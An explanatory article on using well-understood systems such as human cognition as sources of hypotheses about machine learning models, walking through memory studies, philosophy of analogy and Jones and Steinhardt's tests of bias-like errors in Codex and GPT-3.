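# Using Well-Understood Systems to Generate Hypotheses about Machine Learning Models

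## What a reference system is and what it is for

In machine learning research, a reference system is a system that researchers understand better than the model they are studying and that resembles the model in some relevant way. Researchers use it to generate hypotheses about the model, which is called the target model. Human judgement, the brain, biological evolution and complex systems such as economies can all serve as reference systems. For example, a researcher who knows that people tend to remember the start and end of a list better than the middle can ask whether a language model also loses track of the middle.

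### Neural networks, language models and prompts

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, an automatic procedure compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. Large networks have billions of weights, and no person chose any of them, so even a network's developers often cannot tell from its design how it will behave.

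A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. To write a longer passage, the model adds each predicted token to the text and then predicts the next one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing. They then usually fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on a smaller, more specific collection, such as computer code or examples of good answers. The prompt is the text a user gives the finished model to continue or answer.

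Researchers can study a language model from outside, by varying the prompt and recording the output, or from inside, by reading its activations or disabling part of the network to see what changes (ablation). Cognitive scientists have long used a finer division, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to language models. Its three levels are the function that shaped the system, the solutions the system seems to find, and the way its weights and units implement those solutions. Researchers can use a reference system to generate hypotheses at any of these levels.

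### Errors that take many forms

A classifier's errors are easy to describe because it chooses from a fixed set of labels. A researcher can count how often it gives each label to each kind of item and put the counts in a table called a confusion matrix. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, used a table with only four cells. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a long list of objects paired with places, and then asked about one pair at a time whether it had been on the list. The model could wrongly reject a pair from the list or wrongly accept a new one. When each object and place appeared in 20 pairs instead of one, the model accepted 52.5% of new pairs, up from 16.9%, but still recognised 98.8% of the old ones. The separate counts show that the model still remembered the list but was accepting new combinations of familiar objects and places,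 which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

No such table exists for open-ended output. A program can be written in unlimited ways, and any particular answer turns up rarely. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, give the example of code that wrongly deletes all the files in a user's home directory. A model can write that mistake in countless ways, so counting identical outputs will not find it. A benchmark score does little better, because a program that deletes the files gets the same mark as one that harmlessly fails to run. The errors that matter here are qualitative errors, which are kinds of mistake that recur across different prompts even when the outputs differ in wording. To count them, a researcher must already have some idea of what to look for.

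Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with people, whose answers also vary and whose inner workings are also largely hidden. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote questions designed to reveal a particular departure from rational judgement, whatever form the answers took. A systematic departure of this kind is called a cognitive bias. Jones and Steinhardt used the catalogue of known biases as a source of hypotheses about how models might fail, and tested them with similarly tailored questions on models including Codex, an OpenAI system that wrote computer code.

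Jones and Steinhardt define a reference system as one "analogous to the ML models we study in some meaningful way". The definition is loose, but sufficient for its purpose. The two systems need not share a mechanism or resemble each other in general. A researcher can start from one well-documented regularity without a full theory of the reference system, just as Tversky and Kahneman had no full theory of the human mind. Jones and Steinhardt also note that humans are only one possible reference system, and that others, such as evolution or complex systems, may reveal different errors. They add that models may also err in ways that no known system does. For those errors, researchers will need intrinsic methods, which characterise a model's errors without any reference system.

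### Where the idea comes from

Jones and Steinhardt credit the idea to a blog post that Jacob Steinhardt, the second author, wrote earlier in 2022. The post belongs to a series about a different problem, how to predict what future machine learning systems will be like. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) starts from a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a change in quantity can bring about a change in kind. Steinhardt saw the same thing in machine learning. GPT-3, for instance, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. If scale keeps producing such behaviour, known as emergence, then extending today's trends is not enough to predict what future systems will be like.

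*Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, published a week later, asked what else could serve as an "anchor", Steinhardt's word for a class of systems broadly analogous to future models. ("Reference system" is preferable because "anchor" is also the name of a cognitive bias.) According to the overview of the series, *More Is Different for AI*, most discussion of how models might fail was based on either existing models or humans. Steinhardt thought both were useful but neither was sufficient. Studying existing models doesn't reveal abilities that appear only at larger scale. Comparisons with humans are intuitively persuasive, but their record in machine learning is mixed at best. His third anchor was the thought experiment, particularly asking what a perfect optimizer would do in the model's place. This leaves out most of what is known about real neural networks, but it can reveal possibilities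 that the other two anchors miss.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, the post that the 2022 paper cites, Steinhardt recommended using all of these anchors and any others available, arguing that successful forecasters usually average over several points of view. He gave each anchor a numerical weight. A reader objected that the weights were hard to assign in the abstract, since future systems would probably resemble humans only in some respects, and the answer would depend on the question. Steinhardt agreed that it was better to discuss concrete disagreements, though he thought the weights revealed hidden ones.

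The objection is stronger when the aim is to study a model that already exists. A forecaster has to decide how far to trust an analogy because the system doesn't exist yet. Someone studying a present-day model can test a hypothesis on it directly. For that they need a specific claim, and a general judgment of how human-like the model is would help little.

### Borrow, translate, test

The method has three steps. Memory for lists makes a convenient example, because most people have noticed the effect in themselves.

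1. Borrow a regularity. Someone who hears a long shopping list read out once will tend to recall the first few items and the last few, and to lose some from the middle. Psychologists call the advantage of the early items primacy and that of the late items recency. Plotted against position in the list, recall forms a U.

2. Translate it into a prediction about the target model. A language model hears nothing, so the researcher has to decide what corresponds to what. The list might become a long document in the prompt, and recall might become the answer to a question about one fact in it. The prediction is then that accuracy will be lowest when the fact sits in the middle of the document.

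3. Test it. The researcher keeps the fact and the question the same, moves the fact from place to place, and counts the correct answers.

Translating a regularity into predictions takes care, because one regularity can yield several predictions, and some may hold while others fail. Several teams have found the U-shaped curve in language models that answer questions over long texts, where it is called "lost in the middle". But when Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists of 12 words, it recognised every studied word at every position, and they found no effect. This is weak evidence against the curve, because the model made no mistakes whose positions could be compared, and because the task tested recognition, for which the human curve is also flatter than it is for recall.

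Results on longer texts are also mixed. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, accuracy was lowest in the middle on word-level and paragraph-level tasks. But when models had to restore a missing sentence, most did best in the middle. *MGAL* attributes this to shallow cues, such as overlapping words, rather than real understanding of the middle of the document. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no loss in the middle when a Claude model looked up facts that each had a unique description, even with the context window (the span of text a model can take in at once) 97.5% full. Someone relying only on the similarity to human memory would have expected the U-shaped curve in all of these cases.

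A researcher can borrow an explanation as well as a pattern. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) set out to explain the U-shaped recall curve already known in language models. Some psychologists regard the human curve as a sensible adaptation to the need to recall both recent events and events from any time. To test whether the same could hold for language models, Salvatore and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on two tasks taken from memory research. One task was to reproduce a whole list of 64 nouns in any order, and the other was to reproduce only the last few. Models trained on the first task tended to begin recall at the start of the list, while models trained on the second did better on items near the end. Two versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks together showed the U-shaped curve. A larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, still recalled nearly everything when trained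 on both, but it began its recall from both ends.

Salvatore and colleagues then looked inside the networks. In many language models, the first few tokens of a text, known as attention sinks, receive a disproportionate share of the network's attention, the operation by which it weighs earlier tokens against one another. When the researchers disrupted the sinks, the advantage of the early items disappeared, but performance on the task of recalling the last few items did not change. The experiment shows that the two demands are enough to produce the U in small models on artificial lists, but not that they produce it in commercial systems, and other mixtures of training tasks might also produce it. The researchers got the idea of two demands from human memory, but the evidence about attention sinks came entirely from the networks.

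A likeness between two systems is a reason to look for something in the target model, but only a test on that model can show whether it is there. Whether the analogy is good or poor, the hypothesis should be judged by the experiment that tests it. Another of the memory experiments by Cao and colleagues shows why the test is necessary. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often claim later to have seen "sleep", which was not on it. GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of such related words, compared with 5.3% of other words it had not studied. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted none of the related words. The analogy with human memory applies about equally well to all three language models, so it could not have been used to predict this difference.

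### Language models as stand-ins for people

Social scientists have begun to use many of the same experiments for the opposite purpose. They give language models surveys and experiments in place of human participants, hoping to learn about people more cheaply. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the practice of treating models as "silicon samples" that can stand in for respondents. Researchers who use people as a reference system instead start from what is known about people to learn about the model.

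*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who uses a model's answers to make a claim about people has to establish that those answers correspond to people's. When the model itself is the object of study, however, both a match and a mismatch are informative. The missing U in the 12-word lists would be a defect if GPT-4.1 were simulating a person, but it is a modest finding for a researcher who wants to understand the model.

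Doubts about silicon samples therefore do not carry over to reference systems. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that when small changes of wording greatly changed the meaning of a question, the answers of models and people diverged, even for Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychological experiments. It concludes that researchers must check a model against human responses for every new application. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) adds that generating a silicon sample involves many analytic decisions, to which social scientists have so far paid too little attention. Both are reasons not to draw conclusions about people from a model. The second also applies to research on models themselves, since a result that depends on one choice of prompt is weak evidence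 about the model.

Researchers can easily slip from one use to the other. Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 a well-known problem in which people choose differently depending on whether the options are described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. At the probability used in the original study, GPT-3 shifted its choices much as people do. At higher probabilities it consistently took the gamble under both wordings, and Jones and Steinhardt conjecture that people might do the same. They also suggest that GPT-3 could serve as a test-bed for human behaviour. Their experiment supports a conclusion about GPT-3, but settling the conjecture about people would require human participants.

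## How to choose a reference system

Almost any two systems are similar in some ways and different in others. A language model and a person can both answer a question in a full sentence, but only the person gets tired. Choosing a reference system therefore means deciding which similarities and differences matter for a particular prediction. Philosophers of science have long worked on this problem, often using cases from physics and biology, and some of their methods are simple enough to apply to a neural network.

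### Known likenesses, known differences and open questions

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy as a table with one column for the better-known system and one for the other. Paul Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces an example from her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, in which someone compares Earth with the moon to consider whether the moon has humans. Known similarities, such as both being spherical, make up the positive analogy. Known differences, such as Earth having an atmosphere and the moon having none, make up the negative analogy. Questions that the person drawing up the table can't yet answer, such as whether the moon has humans as Earth does, make up the neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* traces the three terms to a 1921 book by John Maynard Keynes.

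Hypotheses come from the neutral analogy. CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models* quotes Hesse's explanation that an analogy can suggest ways to extend a theory because people know more about the analogue than about the theory's own subject. Someone who knows human memory well could list dozens of its properties that nobody has looked for in a language model. The table alone does not show which of these properties are worth testing.

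Counting similarities is an unreliable way to choose a reference system, because there is no agreed way to count properties and people who favour an analogy tend to list more similarities than its critics do. The same problems apply to John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they share any further property is about nine in ten. Some similarities are also irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do.

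A closer resemblance between the reference system and the target can weaken a prediction. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist, or have existed, on Mars. The lakes are more like Mars today, which is frozen, than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, and the microbes survive despite it, so they are better evidence for life on the warmer, ancient Mars.

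### What connects the likeness to the prediction

Hesse's remedy was to require that the properties two systems share be causally related to the property a researcher wants to predict. She also required that the two systems have some observable likeness, and that the system under study not be known to lack anything essential to the reference system. By her standard, the comparison between heat and a fluid failed once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

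These requirements exclude some good analogies, such as Benjamin Franklin's between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that the two shared, including their colour, their crooked path and their ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, only that they occurred together in the laboratory.

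Bartha's later account keeps the useful parts of Hesse's requirements but is less strict about causes. It has two conditions. First, the properties that the reference system shares with the target must have a clear connection, in the reference system, to the property being predicted. The connection may be a cause, a strong correlation or, in mathematics, a proof. Second, the two systems must have no known difference that would break this connection.

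An example from geometry shows how the conditions work. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, a mathematician might guess that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The extra dimension looks like a fundamental difference. To find out whether it matters here, the mathematician lists every assumption in the proof for rectangles and checks whether any is known to fail in three dimensions. If none is, the guess is worth pursuing.

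Philosophers distinguish between a hypothesis that is plausible enough to be worth pursuing and one that is probably true, and Bartha defends his conditions only as a test of the first. An analogy that meets them provides no new evidence about the target, since the researcher already knew every fact in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones, because what counts as relevant depends on the subject. A list of questions is therefore a more realistic guide to choosing a reference system than a formula.

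### Four questions about a candidate

Bartha's conditions lead to three questions about any regularity that a machine learning researcher might borrow. A fourth question is whether the test would be informative.

1. Is the regularity well established in the reference system? If an effect is doubtful in people, its absence from a language model will be hard to interpret. The researcher should also know when the effect occurs. As the memory experiments showed, a pattern that is strong in recall can be weaker in recognition, and a test that overlooks this may look for the effect in the wrong place.

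2. What produces it there? A complete explanation is not necessary. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and noticed that one of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. He did not need to know how morphine worked. But when a regularity has several possible causes, each may imply a different prediction about the target model, so it helps to write them down.

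3. Does the target model have that cause, or a substitute for it? This is where most comparisons between people and language models are weakest. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for cognitive biases in language models, uses the term "cognitive bias" only for behaviour that resembles a human bias. It attributes the behaviour of the models to statistical correlations in their training data, and the human biases to mental shortcuts shaped by evolution and limited resources. A different cause can produce the same effect, but the researcher should be able to say what it might be. Otherwise the analogy provides little reason to expect the effect.

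4. Would the prediction surprise someone who did not use the reference system? Anyone who has used a language model would expect a confusing prompt to lower its accuracy. Confirming this would say nothing in favour of a comparison with human confusion. The reference system is useful when it leads to a more specific prediction, such as which wrong answer will appear or which change to the prompt will make it more common.

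If the answer to one of these questions is no, the analogy contributes less, but the experiment may be easy enough to run anyway. The third and fourth questions often have only partial answers.

### A worked example: anchoring and a code model

Anchoring is the human tendency to stay too close to an initial value when making an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what fraction of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They first asked one group whether the fraction was more or less than 10%, and another group whether it was more or less than 65%. The median estimate was 25% in the first group and 45% in the second.

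To test whether something similar happens in Codex, the code-writing model that Jones and Steinhardt studied, a researcher needs a counterpart to the starting value that can appear in a programming prompt. Jones and Steinhardt chose a function (a named piece of a program that does one job) that resembles a correct solution but contains an error. The table sets out the analogy in Hesse's way.

| Kind of analogy | Person estimating a number | Model completing a program |
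|---|---|---|
| Positive | Sees a suggested value before answering | Receives another function before the one it has to write |
| Positive | The value is of the right kind but wrong | The function is close to a solution but wrong |
| Positive | Can give an answer partway between the suggested value and the truth | Can write a program that mixes the wrong function with a correct solution |
| Negative | Can spend more or less effort on the answer | Does much the same amount of computation for each token |
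| Negative | Gives one number | Writes many lines, each of which can be right or wrong |
| Neutral | Stays too close to the suggested value | Not yet known |
| Neutral | Gives a different answer when the suggested value changes | Not yet known |

Anchoring in humans is well established, and later researchers have repeated and refined the original work. The cause of the effect is less certain. People may start at the suggested value and adjust away from it, but stop too early because further thought takes effort. In some experiments, people adjusted less when taking time was penalized and more when mistakes were penalized, as this explanation predicts. But the suggested value may also change how people use the answer scale, and different cases of anchoring may have different causes.

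If anchoring came only from saving effort, the analogy would give little reason to expect it in Codex, which cannot decide to stop thinking early. But training could also cause anchoring. Codex is probably similar to a version of GPT-3 with 12 billion weights that OpenAI fine-tuned on code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Functions in the same file often have lines in common, so a model trained to predict such files may have learned to reuse nearby code, even when that code is wrong. This is a conjecture about the training data, and the experiment doesn't depend on it, but it gives the researcher a reason to expect anchoring in Codex.

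Part of the prediction is unsurprising, because someone who knew only that language models continue patterns would expect Codex to copy a preceding function now and then. The human finding suggests a more specific prediction. People in the United Nations study moved away from the suggested value of 10% or 65%, but not far enough. The corresponding error in code would be a program that combines parts of the correct solution with parts of the wrong function.

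The researcher can test the analogy on programming problems with known solutions by putting a function before each problem that begins with the first lines of the correct solution and ends with lines that make it fail. If the analogy holds, Codex will solve fewer problems, and its programs will often contain some of the faulty lines without copying the whole function. Replacing those lines with different faulty ones should change the errors to match. If accuracy falls but the faulty lines do not appear in the answers, the extra text has lowered accuracy in some other way and the prediction has failed. Jones and Steinhardt ran a similar test, and the results supported the hypothesis.

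### How much weight human comparisons deserve

The four questions apply to one regularity at a time. In his forecasting posts, Steinhardt instead considered how much each kind of system should influence expectations about future machine learning. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, his largest weights are 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems and 2 for thought experiments. The rest are much smaller: 0.5 for evolution, 0.4 for the economy, 0.3 for humans, 0.2 each for corporations and biological systems, and 0.1 for non-human animals. The three largest weights make up about 84% of the 10.7 total, and the weight for humans about 3%.

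Steinhardt's main reason was that a broad class deserves more weight than a single example. A pattern found in many complex systems may well hold for another one, while a pattern found only in humans may be peculiar to the species. He gave non-human animals the lowest weight, although they are a broad class, because they are hard to study and he expected future systems to be more capable than humans. The figures are approximate. The categories also overlap, since he counted economies, organisations and biological systems as complex systems, and he noted that the weights he would actually use depended on the question.

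That last point is also the main objection to the weights. The reader who found them hard to assign in the abstract thought that assigning them might even do harm. He compared it to rating your support for a country from one to ten, which could make you worse at answering factual questions about that country. The anchoring example supports his view. Comparing Codex to humans helped predict that it would write a mixture of right and wrong code, but the comparison would be a poor guide to how long Codex takes to write it, so no single weight for humans fits both questions.

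Other readers of the series disagreed about comparing networks to humans. One thought the online community hosting the discussion was far too afraid of the comparison. He argued that people who expected artificial intelligence to resemble human intelligence had correctly predicted that brain-inspired networks would succeed, need long training and show human-like limitations. Another pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network gives a wrong answer. He took these as a sign that networks process information in a fundamentally different way from people. Defenders of the comparison replied that the gap might be smaller than it looked, citing an experiment in which people did better than chance at guessing how networks would label images that looked like noise.

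We can't tell from this exchange how good the human comparison is, because its successes were chosen after the fact and nobody had kept a list of all the predictions made from it, including the failures. Another, more cautious reply was that people automatically think about intelligent machines in human terms, so they probably give the comparison too much weight and have to make an effort to consider others.

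Published experiments give a more systematic but mixed record. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites a study in which GPT-3 made the intuitive mistakes that people make on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, while the later ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided them. Another study in the survey found that popular models generally did not reproduce the biases people show when they answer questionnaires, especially after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people prefer. All of these models are now old, but someone who had used GPT-3 to judge how human-like language models are would have been wrong about its successors within a few years, which shows how quickly a comparison can go out of date.

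A more serious concern is that a system's abilities may have a different basis from human ones. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* argues that people understand one another partly through a large, mostly hidden set of shared mental abilities. If an artificial system does not share them, people will find it hard to interpret what it does and predict its effects. The human comparison would then fail when people are most tempted to use it, which is when they are guessing what a fluent but unfamiliar system will do next. This is a strong reason not to infer a model's motives or reasoning from its resemblance to a person, but a much weaker reason to avoid using the comparison to make a specific, testable prediction about its answers.

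### Why a low weight can go with a useful source

Steinhardt's own work shows the difference. He wrote a post on thought experiments dated 18 January 2022, and in the next post he gave human psychology about 3% of his weight. In February, he and Jones published a paper that took all its main hypotheses from human psychology.

The two positions are consistent because a wrong analogy harms a forecaster more than an experimenter. A forecaster who trusts it may hold a false belief for years, while an experimenter loses only the time spent testing it. Suppose one in ten hypotheses borrowed from human psychology holds for a particular model. A forecaster should have little confidence in any of them, but a researcher who can test ten in a month can expect to find about one kind of error that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

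Steinhardt's objection to single examples also matters less here. Studying one species reveals little about the full range of possible minds, but a researcher looking for hypotheses needs detail more than variety, and psychologists have studied human judgement in great detail. Jones and Steinhardt could adapt the questions from the experiments that revealed each bias, as well as the findings. They could not have done this with a general principle about complex systems.

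An analogy also influences what researchers look for, and testing does not remove that risk. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. They searched the spectra of the elements for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object, but the spectra were later explained by quantum theory. A researcher who takes every hypothesis from human psychology can make a similar mistake even if each experiment is sound, because none of the experiments would be designed to find errors that models make and people don't.

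## From a human bias to a test: the code-generation study

Jones and Steinhardt presented their study at NeurIPS in 2022. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores don't show what current systems can do. The study is still worth following in detail because, for each of four human biases, it goes from a psychological finding to a count of one specific error.

They worked mainly with code, where errors are easy to detect because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Their models were Codex (the davinci-001 version) and CodeGen, a code-writing model from Salesforce with 6.2 billion weights. Both always generated the most probable next token, so each prompt produced a single program.

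Most of the prompts came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function, which contains its name and inputs, and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, with a few examples. Each problem also has a correct solution and test cases, which the model doesn't normally see. A model's accuracy is the percentage of its programs that pass every test.

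### How the experiments work

Each experiment started with a prompt transformation, a change that should leave the correct answer the same but that a human bias suggests will cause a particular error. Jones and Steinhardt compared the model's accuracy on the original and changed prompts, then searched the programs for a sign of the predicted error, such as a line copied from a part of the prompt unrelated to the problem.

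A fall in accuracy alone would not show which hypothesis was right, so the researcher also searches the model's programs for the predicted error. This limits which hypotheses the researcher can test, because the error must be recognisable in many differently written programs. But the search requires only the model's outputs. Jones and Steinhardt used no training data, weights or token probabilities, so the same prompts can test any model that writes code.

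### Framing: an unrelated function

In the best-known demonstration of the framing effect, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease threatening 600 people. When they offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 28% of participants took the gamble. When they described the same options as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that everyone would die, 78% took the gamble.

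Jones and Steinhardt reasoned by loose analogy that, since people had responded to wording that made no difference to the problem, a code model might respond to irrelevant material in its prompt. They added a function before each HumanEval problem, using the first line and docstring of another randomly chosen problem and a body of one useless line. Without this addition, Codex solved 32.9% of the problems and CodeGen solved 25.6%.

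| Line in the unrelated function | Codex: problems solved | Codex: programs containing the line | CodeGen: problems solved | CodeGen: programs containing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% | 1.5% | 79.3% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% | 2.1% | 78.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% | 4.2% | 72.6% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% | 3.6% | 64.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% | 11.0% | 58.2% |

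Some of these lines also appear in ordinary programs, so the test measures how much more often Codex wrote them on the modified prompts. On the original prompts, Codex wrote `return False` 11.5% of the time and `pass` 9.7% of the time. Averaged over the five lines, the rate rose from 4.5% on the original prompts to 81% on the modified ones. Codex often wrote `return False` even when the function's first line specified another return type, such as a number.

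The experiment didn't include an unrelated function with a correct body for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the fall in accuracy any unrelated function would have caused. The copied lines suggest that the useless body caused most of the fall.

### Anchoring: a function that starts well and goes wrong

The anchoring experiment tested the earlier prediction that Codex would mix a correct solution with the misleading function placed before it. Jones and Steinhardt gave the misleading function the same name and inputs as the function Codex had to write. It began with up to eight lines of the correct solution, then went wrong. They then added the problem itself, followed by the same correct lines for Codex to continue.

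In one ending, the faulty lines printed each of the function's inputs. For a problem that asked for the elements two lists have in common, these lines were a loop that went through both lists and printed them. Codex reused the loop but added the test from a correct solution inside it, which adds an element to the answer if it is present. The program checks each element of the first list against that same list, so it returns all of them.

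The table gives some of the Codex results with this ending. The number of problems falls as the prompt includes more of the solution, because Jones and Steinhardt left out any problem that the extra lines would have completed.

| Correct lines given | Problems | Solved without the misleading function | Solved with it | Programs containing the loop | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 32.9% | 34.1% | 12.8% | 7.3% |
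| 1 | 127 | 47.2% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| 3 | 107 | 57.0% | 46.7% | 43.9% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 82 | 64.6% | 51.2% | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| 8 | 47 | 70.2% | 57.4% | 31.9% | 14.9% |

The misleading function lowered Codex's accuracy by 10 to 31 points when the prompt contained at least one correct line. When the prompt contained none, accuracy rose slightly, an exception to the fall that Jones and Steinhardt describe as consistent. This exception is important for explaining the effect.

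Subtracting the exact copies leaves between 16% and 31% of programs, which mixed the loop with something else, again when the prompt included at least one correct line. Some of these programs were correct, because a valid solution can use the loop, so the misleading function influenced more programs than it made incorrect.

The other faulty ending joined the inputs as text and returned the result with the line `return tmp`. That line then appeared in 26% to 46% of Codex's programs, while exact copies made up only 7% to 12%. Changing the faulty lines changed the errors to match, as the analogy predicts. Jones and Steinhardt also checked whether the models copied the misleading function because it shared a name with the one they had to write, but giving the two functions different names made little difference.

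### Availability and attribute substitution

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the letters r and k are more often the first or third letter of a word. People tended to say the first. The third is more common, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. From this heuristic, Jones and Steinhardt inferred that Codex might replace the required solution with a related one that was more common in its training data.

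To test this, Jones and Steinhardt used simple arithmetic. Programmers often square numbers and then add them, for instance to calculate a distance, and less often add them and then square the total. The researchers assumed the first order was also more common on GitHub, but did not count. They paired each of three operations on two numbers with each of four operations on one number, and asked for each of the 12 pairs in both orders.

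Codex was right on 50% of the prompts with the common order and 17% of those with the other order. Where changing the order led to an error, 75% of the programs used the common order instead. In one case, Codex correctly named its function `square_sum` but squared the numbers before adding them.

These percentages come from very few programs. With 12 pairs, the number of correct programs fell from six to two, and the 75% is probably three programs out of four. In a control experiment, Jones and Steinhardt replaced the instruction with a function name and a comment describing the function, which is more like ordinary code. Codex then wrote 54.1% of the programs correctly, and 27.2% of its errors were reversals to the common order, which is consistent with three reversals among 11 errors. Codex never reversed the order in the other direction, as the hypothesis predicts, but three cases are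 weak evidence.

Attribute substitution is the tendency to answer a hard question by answering an easier one. A professor judging a candidate's chances of tenure may instead judge how impressive the candidate's job talk was. Jones and Steinhardt thought Codex might take a similar shortcut and use a function's name instead of its description. They asked it for simple functions whose names contradicted their descriptions, such as a function called `product_plus_2` that adds its inputs.

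Accuracy before the change was 100% because the study used only requests that Codex had already answered correctly. With a contradictory name, accuracy fell to about 4%. When the name was part of the written instruction, 80% of the programs did what the name suggested, compared with 70% when it was in the first line of the function, below the instruction. When the name came before the description, 52% did what it suggested and another 44% were wrong in some other way. Moving the name changed how many of the errors were of the predicted kind, but it did not restore accuracy.

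### Deleting the wrong files

Jones and Steinhardt then used attribute substitution to look for errors that are harmful and hard to undo, which they call high-impact errors. They asked Codex to write programs that delete every file that uses all the packages on a list (a package is a ready-made collection of code). A correct program must confirm that a file uses every listed package before deleting it. They hypothesized that Codex would use a simpler check, such as looking for only the first package or for any one of them.

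The researchers tested ten lists of each length from one to six packages and read the programs to classify the errors. With one or two packages, Codex was right 90% of the time. With three or more, at least 80% of its programs would have deleted files they should have kept. As the lists grew longer, more of the programs checked only for the first package. For one prompt that named four packages, Codex wrote a program that deleted any file that used the first.

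The sudden change between two packages and three may be due to the prompts' wording rather than the number of packages. Prompts with two packages asked for files that import "both" of them, while longer lists used "all of", and Codex may have handled "both" better. A test that used the same wording throughout would separate the two explanations. The growing reliance on the first package is harder to explain by wording, since the wording did not change again after three.

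A wrong deletion is worse than a program that doesn't run, because it may appear to work and the user may not find out until they need one of the files. When Jones and Steinhardt put a description below the function's first line instead of giving an instruction, wrong deletions remained common, but more programs failed harmlessly, for example by importing packages endlessly. Accuracy alone would not show this change in risk.

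### The GPT-3 experiments

With GPT-3, the researchers could stay closer to the original psychology research. Jones and Steinhardt used 14 of the 15 questions from a 1995 anchoring study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, such as how long the Mississippi is. They first stated a bound above or below the true answer, for example that the river was longer than 1,000 miles, and then asked the question. The bounds were 20% or 50% away from the true answer.

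Each question had one upper and one lower bound, so there were 28 trials for each size of bound. With the 50% bounds, 12 answers moved towards the bound, 3 moved away, 4 did not change and 9 were gibberish. With the 20% bounds, 8 moved towards it, 3 moved away, 3 did not change and 14 were gibberish.

A sign test gives a rough measure of the strength of this evidence. Leaving out the unchanged and unusable answers, it calculates the probability that tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the remaining answers did. That probability is about 0.035 for the larger bounds, which split 12 against 3, and about 0.23 for the smaller bounds, which split 8 against 3. There is therefore some evidence that the larger bounds pull answers towards them, but little evidence that the smaller ones do. The figure of 0.035 is probably too low, because each question appears twice and the two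 answers are not independent.

The comparison to people also has a problem. When GPT-3 changed its estimate, it gave the bound itself as its answer 67% of the time. Someone who has just read that a river is longer than 1,000 miles should not answer 1,000. Jones and Steinhardt note that other answers fell between the bound and the original estimate, as human answers do, but copying seems to have been more common.

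For the disease problem, they used a later version of GPT-3, davinci-002, and 704 prompts. They varied the population size and the fraction saved, and they switched the order and labels of the options so that a preference for "Option A" could not produce the result. When the fraction saved was below a half, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3% of the time if the prompt described lives saved and 60.0% if it described deaths. Above a half, the figures were 84.4% and 93.8%. This is much better evidence than the anchoring result because the sample is larger and the design rules out a preference for one label or position.

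### Likely text as a rival explanation

Codex learned to continue code the way code on GitHub usually continues. That might explain its errors without any similarity to human judgement. On GitHub, for example, a function called `product_plus_2` presumably returns a product plus two. Jones and Steinhardt partly accept this explanation. They suggest that programs on GitHub may match their names more often than their descriptions, and that one unfinished function, containing only `pass`, may often follow another. They write that their results show how "optimizing likelihood could be at odds with human intent".

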